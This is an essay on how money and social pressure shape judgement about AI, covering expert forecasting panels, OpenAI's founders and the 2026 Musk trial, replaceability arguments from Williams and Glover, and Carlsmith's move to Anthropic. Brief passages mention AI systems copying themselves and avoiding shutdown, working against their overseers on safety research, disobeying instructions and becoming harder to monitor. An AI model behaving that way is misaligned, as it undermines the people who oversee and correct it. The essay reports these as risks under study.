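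### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The Institute now runs a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and the public. In the first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If that happens, the 60% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. The score would be the same whether it took one year or fifteen, so it can hide a large error about timing.

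One of the panel's forecasts about software soon looked too low. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert, answering in April or May, expected the best figure by the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

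Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters who answered both surveys raised their rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, while the experts raised theirs by 0.20. Among those who expect the panel to generally agree this century that AGI exists, the median date is now 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Results seem to persuade superforecasters more readily than arguments do, as the sceptics in the 2023 project said of themselves, though the people in these surveys are not the same ones who argued in 2022.

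Experts also expect faster progress to be more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. An expert who has repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress should therefore suspect that her overall estimate of the danger is also too low.

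Readers of these surveys need to check what panellists were asked to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed correcting after readers noticed that it had treated predictions of how the panel would later vote as probabilities of the events themselves. The AGI dates above are likewise forecasts of when most panellists will agree that AGI has arrived, which they may do only after a delay.

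### Good scores and unprecedented events

The people with no career in AI underestimated its progress the most, so having nothing at stake doesn't guarantee good judgement. Superforecasters may also have a view to protect, since they earned their reputation partly by doubting dramatic predictions, a habit that made their AI forecasts less accurate. Critics say that staff at the AI companies underpredict progress too. These tournaments don't isolate the effect of a salary or shares from an AI company, because nobody assigned those at random or compared people who had them with people who didn't.

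AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so an employee worried about her own bias can easily get a second opinion on those questions from an AI. She has no such check on questions about the distant future. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on extreme risks comes slowly and that good short-term stand-ins are hard to find.

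Skilled forecasters do well by asking how often something has happened before, but this can mislead them when it has rarely happened. One question in the Good Judgment Project asked whether government forces would be in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly went lower as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on a scale where 2 is the worst possible, and untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31. The trained teams' method still did better over 199 questions, but extinction can happen only once, so forecasters can't rely on doing well on average over many such events.

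Being right about how fast AI will advance also doesn't settle how dangerous it is. In the 2023 project, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, yet their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would narrow this gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap.

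Even waiting until 2100 might not help much. Suppose someone thinks the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right estimate of extinction from AI, and humanity survives the century. Her confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise to

0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) ≈ 50.7%

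## OpenAI's founders, their private records and the 2026 trial

People's accounts of their motives can sometimes be compared with what they wrote at the time, even if forecasts of extinction may never be tested. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed emails, text messages and a private journal from 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether a charity could build AGI. Historians have no comparable records for most of the staff at Los Alamos.

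Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept a journal, and Musk's lawyers and OpenAI each published the passages that helped their side. We therefore know much more about Brockman's private thoughts than about those of Musk or Sam Altman, who may have had similar thoughts without writing them down.

### From charity to company

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December Altman, Musk, Brockman, the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI as a nonprofit. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) reports that its backers pledged $1 billion to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free of commercial pressure. The Information quotes the founding documents, under which OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain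 of any person".

Within two years the founders had decided they needed far more money. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever argued in the summer of 2017 that progress depended mainly on running bigger experiments, and that the hardware for AGI would cost under $10 billion. In July 2017, Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. The founders negotiated for about six weeks over a for-profit company, but the talks failed because they couldn't agree on who would control it. Musk left in February 2018.

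In March 2019 OpenAI announced a profit-making subsidiary. It capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any surplus going to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion over time. The nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. Within five days, after pressure from Microsoft and the employees, Altman was back and a new board was taking over.

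In October 2025, after nearly a year of negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of it. Microsoft owns 27%, and other investors and employees own the remaining 47%. The Foundation formally controls the company, but Murray and Andhov think that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder.

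### The letter of September 2017

On 20 September 2017, near the end of the negotiations, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had kept several concerns to themselves because they feared Musk and Altman would think less of them or walk away.

They worried mainly that Musk's terms could give him absolute control of AGI. He had told them he didn't want that, but he had also insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job. They had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was really trying to achieve. They asked him why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They also asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how AGI connected to his political goals.

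They then admitted that during the negotiation they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their equity was good enough. They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

This message is the closest thing in the case to a direct observation of money affecting judgement. Brockman and Sutskever wrote it within weeks of the events and sent it to the two people whose good opinion they most needed. The lapse they described is also one that Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict. The prospect of a good return had let them avoid thinking about whether one man should control AGI, without convincing them that he should.

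Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. According to Brockman's notes from that November, Musk complained that he had provided 70% of the cash contributions, so by being candid they had put most of OpenAI's income at risk. Altman replied in a one-line email that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, but he did not answer the questions about his motives.

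### Brockman's journal

In the same month, Brockman wrote in his journal that this was their only chance to get away from Musk, and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the judge quoted such passages in the January 2026 order that sent the case to trial.

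Brockman gave his own explanation on the witness stand in May, as the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports. He said the founders had already recognised the need for a for-profit and had to choose between accepting Musk's terms and building a company without him. He said that if he could reach a billion dollars, he would feel "good" and would not care, financially, which they chose. He had really been asking himself, he said, which choice would make him want to get out of bed and do the work.

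That reading fits the surrounding lines, which compare the two paths. But it still means he was considering whether each path would bring him a personal fortune, less than two years after he had helped to found a charity.

Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion by the time of the trial, and he had invested no money of his own, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not given $29 billion of it to the nonprofit if he would have been content with $1 billion. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had built OpenAI with "blood, sweat and tears" since Musk left. Molo repeated the question several times, and the judge said that Brockman "hasn't really answered the question".

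SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also answered that when he received the stake in 2018, there was no sign OpenAI would ever succeed financially. This is a fair defence of how he came to own it, since Musk himself put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant without drastic change at 0% that December. It is less convincing as a reason for keeping the whole stake once it was worth thirty times the sum he had named.

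Other testimony concerned possible conflicts of interest. According to The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*, Brockman had planned to give the nonprofit $100,000 but never did. In 2017 Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, in his family office, the firm that manages Altman's wealth. The manager of Musk's family office warned Musk that Brockman would have "greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Brockman also owned shares in Cerebras, a chip maker, while OpenAI was planning to buy its chips, and he had urged OpenAI to merge with it. He said he had told colleagues about the shares but had not told Musk directly.

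### The passages about lying

Musk's lawyers relied most on Brockman's notes from 6 November 2017. In their filing, they quoted his line that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", which made him seem to be hiding a plan. The founders used "B-corp" to mean a company with a public purpose.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes more of the entry. Musk's liaison had told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for a time. Just before the words about a lie, Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed and that he didn't want to say it. In context, he seems to be deciding against making a false promise. Later in the entry, he wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt".

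Another line, in which Brockman foresaw a nasty fight, is harder to explain away. He wrote that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit without him. OpenAI replies that the founders had shared their preference with Musk and his staff, and that nobody ever told him they had accepted his terms. But Roytburg reports that Brockman and Altman assured Musk, in a meeting on the day of the entry, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. If they did, Brockman knew the assurance was misleading. OpenAI's extracts also leave out the question about $1 billion and a line from a few days later, quoted by Roytburg, about how nice it would be "to be making the billions".

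### What the verdict decided

Musk sued in 2024. He wanted about $150 billion in damages for the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the restructuring. His main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had used his donations for something other than their intended purpose. According to FindLaw, the time limit for suing is two years for unjust enrichment and three for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that he could not sue over any harm from before August 2021, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

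On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, all nine jurors agreed in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said she had been prepared to dismiss them "on the spot" because so much evidence supported the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

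The jurors therefore never decided whether the founders had made Musk a binding promise, broken it, or enriched themselves at a charity's expense. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also never considered OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted wrongly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. In March 2025 the judge had called it a "toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that Musk would probably need an explicit promise that OpenAI would never create a for-profit subsidiary, and doubted that such a promise existed.

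Musk said he would appeal but had not formally done so at the time of Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), which follows the case into August. That month, his unfair competition claims were still pending and the two sides were in court-ordered mediation.

Even a ruling on the promise would not have settled whether the founders' values had changed. People can keep their legal promises to a donor while caring less about the cause, and they can break a promise because they have learned that keeping it would defeat the cause.

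The trial produced some evidence about honesty as well as motives. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Murati now runs a competing company, but she was under oath. Two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness.

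### Whether money and control changed them

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and became a company worth $852 billion. That change may suggest that money corrupted the founders, and the best support for this is the September letter, in which two of them said that money had swayed their decisions. But showing that their values eroded requires knowing what they valued at the start, and nobody has produced a private record of what Brockman wanted in 2015. The founding documents are a poor substitute, because a person can sincerely sign up to a charitable purpose and still hope to get rich.

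A later starting point for comparison is November 2017, when Brockman wrote that it would be morally bankrupt to convert the nonprofit without Musk. Sixteen months later, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm without him. But by then Musk had resigned and had told OpenAI to pursue billions of dollars a year. OpenAI sent him the announcement in advance, and his only request was that it make clear he had no financial interest. OpenAI also says he turned down several offers of equity. This gives Brockman a decent reason for having changed his mind, if the wrong he had feared was taking the charity from a donor who was still part of it.

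OpenAI's explanation is that the mission needed capital. Sutskever was arguing on technical grounds for more computing power in June 2017, before the negotiations over equity began. Musk wanted different terms but agreed that OpenAI needed money, writing in December 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The founders also underestimated how much they would need. Microsoft alone has invested more than the $10 billion that Sutskever expected the hardware to cost. If the founders had invented the need in order to get rich, they would probably have exaggerated it.

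But the private notes contain other reasons. That November, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make it move faster at that point. According to the same notes, Altman was considering a for-profit because he wanted Brockman and Sutskever to be motivated. He said that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, they should work out the B-corp.

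A need for capital also explains the investors' shares better than it explains Brockman's. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people over pay and almost nothing else, so equity may have been necessary to keep staff. It might have helped keep Brockman too, since the founders had considered quitting to start something of their own. But Altman stayed, and he has repeatedly said that he owns no equity in OpenAI.

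The documents fit best with the founders having had mixed motives by 2017, and perhaps from the start. In November 2015, before OpenAI existed, Musk told Altman that combining a nonprofit salary with stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran, "muddies the alignment of incentives". But almost everyone has mixed motives, so this explanation is hard to refute and doesn't show how much the money mattered.

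To tell whether money or the mission mattered more to Brockman, we would need a decision in which the two conflicted. Challenging Musk over control served both motives, because although it risked OpenAI's main source of funds, Brockman had also written that Musk's terms would ruin the economics. The $29 billion is a better test. By Brockman's account, money beyond the first billion would not have affected his choice in 2017, and the nonprofit could presumably have used it. *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (Park, 2026) reports that Forbes still put his fortune at $25.5 billion in September 2026. He may yet give it away, and whether he does will be better evidence of his motives than anything he said in court.

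The founders' motives are also only part of the reason OpenAI changed. Some staff who disliked its direction left, a few of them after signing agreements not to criticise it, so the organisation's values could have changed even if no founder's had.

### Musk by the same standard

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and got no shares in return. The trial revealed no financial sacrifice as large on the other side. He also asked for any damages to go to the nonprofit instead of to him. Winning would still have helped him, because it could have severely weakened the main competitor of his AI company, xAI.

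Musk's records from 2017 look much like Brockman's. According to OpenAI, he wanted to own a majority of the equity and be chief executive, and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. That September he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation as OpenAI's proposed new form. He told the others on a call that they must not "lose moral high ground" in the transition, which sounds more like concern for appearances than for the charity.

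OpenAI accuses Musk of demanding absolute control, but in the email where he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", he also said he expected this to change quickly. He imagined a board of up to 16 people, of whom he would appoint four, giving him 25% of the votes on a full board. But nobody could join unless all but one of the existing members agreed, so with four seats on an early board of seven, he could have blocked every newcomer and kept his majority. Brockman and Sutskever were right to worry that the outcome would depend on whether his intentions lasted.

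Musk's view of for-profit AI mostly varied with who would be in charge. He backed a company that he would control, then asked the other founders to commit to a nonprofit, then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. The one exception came in January 2018, when, by OpenAI's account, he supported raising money through a for-profit subsidiary, then changed his mind within weeks. In February 2023 he told Altman that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He formed xAI on 9 March, and on 22 March he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest model. He may have believed the letter, but a pause would also have given his new company time to catch up.

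Most of these records come from OpenAI, which chose them to discredit Musk. They show that control mattered a great deal to him in 2017, but without earlier private records of his, we can't tell whether it always had.

### The ring of power

In April 2026, shortly before the trial, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house. He responded with a blog post that reflected on the conflicts between AI companies, and wrote that AGI has a "real 'ring of power' dynamic" and "makes people do crazy things". The ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings* gives its owner power over others and corrupts nearly everyone who touches it.

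PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reports that he was referring to "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not to AGI itself. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring, and said OpenAI wanted a voice but not all the power.

The 2017 letter shows how people who start out afraid of that philosophy can come to adopt it. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Musk responded by seeking control himself, which made the others fear the same thing of him. Each could see his own wish for control as protecting the world from someone else's, so the conflict could grow without any of them being greedy.

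AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the founders had never wanted AGI under any one person's control, "no matter how good their intents are". That principle applies to Altman as much as to Musk. He too had wanted to be chief executive in 2017, for reasons that his co-founders found hard to follow, and he returned to the job in 2023 after the board had used its power to remove him.

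### The November 2026 statement

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* quotes their commitment that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it if that meant humans losing control over the future.

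The emphasis was different in 2023, when Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and might require global surveillance that could still fail, so "we have to get it right". That view is compatible with the 2026 commitment, because a company can refuse to build something that it doesn't think the world can prevent. But refusing goes against the argument for founding OpenAI, which was that someone would build AGI anyway and it had better not be Google. If a careless rival were close to superintelligence, that argument would favour building it first, even with poor safeguards, which the 2026 commitment would rule out.

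Altman and Brockman may have changed their position because they learned something. They said that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, which is a good reason for more caution. The change also went against their financial interests, at least on paper, since a limit or a pause could slow a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI had already paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

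Other explanations are less flattering. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that the statement came hours after Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay to his company's next model. Shared limits would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and Altman and Brockman still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

The pledge has not yet required OpenAI to give up anything that outsiders can measure, because it applies only to a choice the company has not reached. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. The most important detail is who decides whether a particular system would surrender human control. If OpenAI's leaders decide this themselves, they will have an enormous financial interest in how they answer a vague question, much as Brockman and Sutskever did in 2017 when they decided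 that their equity was good enough and stopped asking about control.

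## Taking the job: Bernard Williams's chemist and Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Unlike OpenAI's founders, who could argue about what kind of organisation to build, most people who work on AI decide only whether to join one that already exists. This is the last decision they make before the organisation's pay and their new colleagues can influence them, so what they write at that point is unusually useful evidence.

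### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar decision in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). In that book, J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall, and Williams attacked it. In one of Williams's examples, which appears in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins.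 If George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with much more zeal.

On Williams's account, a utilitarian has to tell George to accept the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would advance more slowly. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* notes that his wife doesn't object to the research.

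Williams objected to how utilitarians reach this answer. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he called negative responsibility. By that standard, if George turns down the job and his rival invents a new nerve gas, George shares the blame. Williams replied that the rival has his own intentions, and that George's refusal gives the rival an opportunity but doesn't make him take it. He added that most people who say "you leave me with no alternative" are lying.

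Williams's main complaint, according to Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), was about integrity. He used the word to mean acting from the convictions that make people who they are, rather than honesty. George's opposition to these weapons is one of those convictions, but utilitarianism requires him to treat it as one preference among many and to set it aside whenever other people's plans change the total. If a lazier rival had applied, the total might have favoured refusing, and George would have had to turn the job down.

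Williams rejected the reply that a utilitarian's total should include the harm the job would do to George himself. If taking the job is the best thing to do, George's guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards, and a consistent utilitarian should give it no weight. A utilitarian who did count it would also have to count the discomfort that a prejudiced majority feels at the sight of a minority. A utilitarian is more likely to call George squeamish. But George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and if he learns to see it as just an unpleasant sensation, like a headache, he loses part of his moral identity.

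Working at an AI company can also affect someone's judgement. An employee who has taught herself to dismiss unease as squeamishness will find it harder to notice when the company does something she would once have refused to take part in.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

George's older colleague was using the replaceability argument, that taking a harmful job does little harm because someone else, perhaps worse, would otherwise take it. Jonathan Glover, a philosopher more sympathetic than Williams to judging actions by their consequences, examined this argument in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation).

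The usual retort is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this failed because a weapons scientist can describe his action more exactly, and ask what would happen if every biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. Nothing much would change, as the scientist originally argued.

Glover found better objections in the side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respected among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who accepts, planning to work as slowly as he can without losing the job, has to deceive people every day, and the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life. If the job makes him disgusted with himself, he may also lose the self-respect that people need to behave well.

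These objections are not always decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects has little influence to lose, and Glover accepted that the consequences might favour taking the job. Some people would still refuse, on what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's view that lies may rule the world but not with his help. Glover replied that other people suffer the consequences when someone refuses in order to keep his own hands clean. He also trusted moral feelings less than Williams did. An atheist raised to attend church may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday, and he loses no integrity by ignoring the feeling. An employee's unease is therefore a reason to reconsider her work, but it doesn't prove that the work is wrong.

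Glover dealt separately with the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they have qualms, so each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the damage. Similarly, if 3,000 employees together bring a dangerous AI system forward by a year, an equal share is about three hours each (8,760 hours / 3,000), which seems negligible even though the system still arrives a full year earlier.

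George's case is also unusual because he would be worse at the harmful job than the man who would replace him. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours points out that getting an offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the next candidate, so if the work is harmful, you would do more harm than they would. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably increases how much work they get done.

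If people who join to do good discount the harm because someone else would have done it anyway, they have to discount the good in the same way. Suppose a safety researcher would prevent ten serious faults a year and bring the next model forward by ten days, while the runner-up would prevent eight faults and bring it forward by eight days. By taking the job, she prevents two more faults than he would and brings the model forward by two more days. If she takes credit for all ten faults but blames herself for only two days, she overstates the good she does relative to the harm. The runner-up may be good, too. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, which a researcher wrote shortly before joining a company's safety team, notes that far more people want these jobs than the teams can hire.

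### Carlsmith's reasons

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power. In November 2025 he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was about to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and the document describing how Claude should behave.

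Unlike George, Carlsmith already had a job he valued, and he thought the new work was worth doing for its own sake. But he too was joining an organisation he believed might do terrible harm. He thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He said that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face that fact. He also believed that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

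Carlsmith also thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could, and it relied on either getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem. People would be lucky if safety turned out not to require big scientific advances made in a hurry. Otherwise, they would have to rely on AI systems to make those advances under intense commercial pressure, even though they would struggle to check the systems' work and the systems might be working against them.

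Carlsmith did not think that benefits such as better medicine justified the danger. The only viable justification he saw for building superintelligence was that someone else would build it anyway. He warned that people can use this argument badly, for example when they really want to be "part of the action". Some of Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos may have used it in this way.

He had several reasons for going anyway. The job suited his background, and after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he wanted to see how they worked. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, because a leading company can set safety standards, share research on the newest models and warn governments credibly. But he was less sure of this than he wanted to be, and he distrusted any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He also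 thought that someone can do good work inside a harmful organisation, so his decision did not depend entirely on the company's overall effect.

He acknowledged an important objection to this job, which is that most of the danger from misalignment may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions would not help much.

Greg Colbourn, replying to Carlsmith's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". That isn't quite fair, because someone can describe a decision's drawbacks honestly and still think the benefits are greater. An automated review posted by another reader made a more serious criticism, that Carlsmith had not explored how rationalisation might lead many worried researchers to similar reasons for joining. If 50 of them each conclude that their case is special, some are probably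 wrong, and candid public explanations won't show which. Carlsmith did worry that Anthropic was already absorbing too many safety researchers, which could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. He had no safeguard against this and said he was mostly "biting the bullet".

### How he planned to protect his judgement

Carlsmith expected the job to affect what he could say in public. Before he started, he and Anthropic agreed that Anthropic would have to approve only what he wrote about his work there. He could write freely about anything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself, and he would keep the communications staff informally updated. He admitted that social pressure, confidential information and lack of time could still keep him quiet. If he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat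 that as a strong reason to leave. But he would still pass this test even if the job changed what he wanted to write, for example by gradually making him less interested in criticising AI companies.

He also feared that the company would change his beliefs directly, since people readily absorb the views of those around them. As safeguards, he had published many of his main views before joining, and he planned to stay in touch with people who had a variety of opinions. He refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. Under Briggs's repair of the Reflection principle, that is reasonable if he expects evidence to change his views, but he had just described how the company might change them without evidence.

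Unlike most employees, Carlsmith has a dated, published record of his views from before he took the job. That record would be more useful if his announcement had given an exact figure. "Double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%, so his estimate could fall from 50% to 12% without contradicting the announcement.

He also worried that his joining would lead other people to trust Anthropic more than he did, so he published his disagreements. He was much more worried about misalignment than he thought the typical Anthropic employee was, and he might have pushed harder for regulation. He thought it was bad that the company had once used secret non-disparagement agreements, in which departing staff promise not to criticise it. He had also heard that its staff were overconfident about how far it would put safety before profit, and he planned to form his own view after joining.

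Williams set aside the effect of George's example on others because George was not a public figure. Carlsmith was much better known in his field, and his candour may have partly defeated its purpose. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that he felt good about the move because Carlsmith seemed exceptionally thoughtful and earnest.

Finally, Carlsmith said he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably afford to leave Anthropic, and to see its shares and his other AI investments lose value. He acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

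### The dispute over equity

A critic in the comments under Carlsmith's post did not think this was enough. Carlsmith addressed him as Adam, and he was probably Adam Scholl, who had raised a similar concern in April 2024 under Holden Karnofsky's post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president. He told Scholl that she was not planning to sell all of her shares.

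The critic asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. The critic argued that someone whose work includes judging an AI system should first make sure they won't lose a huge sum if they judge it unsafe. Ideally, he thought, people who influence risk assessments would also sell their shares in other AI companies. But he thought the conflict was far worse with shares in their own employer, because they have much more influence over that company's value.

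An Anthropic employee who held equity replied that the equity hardly affected their decisions. They had found it easy to pledge half of it to charity and put little effort into reducing their taxes. They could not remember thinking about their shares while arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. They said they were biased in many other ways, including by the people around them, their secure and prestigious job, a reluctance to hurt feelings and the appeal of having inside knowledge. They guessed that deciding to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects someone's outlook on these questions at least ten times as much as equity does.

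Another commenter objected that people do not notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that this was a risk and that outsiders were entitled not to believe them. The company-sale experiments partly support both the commenter and the employee. The hired agents underestimated their own bias, but the bias seemed to come more from taking a side than from the few dollars at stake.

Even if the employee is right about friends and colleagues, that does not justify accepting the shares, because someone can reduce both the social bias and the financial one. One commenter argued that people should refuse equity and also make an explicit plan for handling the influence of the people they spend most time with. The commenter thought pessimists about AI need such a plan too.

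Refusing equity might make an employee less persuasive inside the company, because when she argues for an expensive delay, she can't tell her colleagues that she would lose money along with them. That appeal is less likely to work on the public, because many people already assume that AI companies talk about extinction to attract business.

When an employee pledges equity to charity, the charity also loses money if the shares fall, even though giving the money away looks like a compromise. In an invented example, an employee holds $4 million in equity and has pledged half of it to a charity, and her company matches the gift one for one. If a safety delay cut the value of the shares by 10%, her own half would fall from $2 million to $1.8 million, a loss of $200,000. The charity would receive $3.6 million from her and the company instead of $4 million, a loss of $400,000.

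Anthropic's terms are different. According to an employee in the same discussion, fairly early staff get a three-for-one match on up to half of their equity, and later staff get a one-for-one match on up to a quarter. The table applies each arrangement to the same $4 million and the same 10% fall, assuming that the company's contribution also falls in value.

| Arrangement | Employee loses | Charity loses | Total |
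|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Half pledged, matched one for one | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Half pledged, matched three for one | $200,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A quarter pledged, matched one for one | $300,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

The pledge changes the conflict of interest without removing it. If the employee cares only about her own wealth, the pledge makes the delay easier to accept. But if she cares as much about the charity's money as about her own, every version of the pledge gives her more reason to oppose the delay. She may also find that motive harder to distrust, because she would be defending other people's money.

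The employee who defended equity replied that, even without shares, they would have had almost as strong a charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because colleagues had pledged so much to similar causes. If so, refusing equity would leave most of the charitable conflict in place. The same conflict would affect people at charities that hope for the money, including those who are supposed to criticise AI companies.

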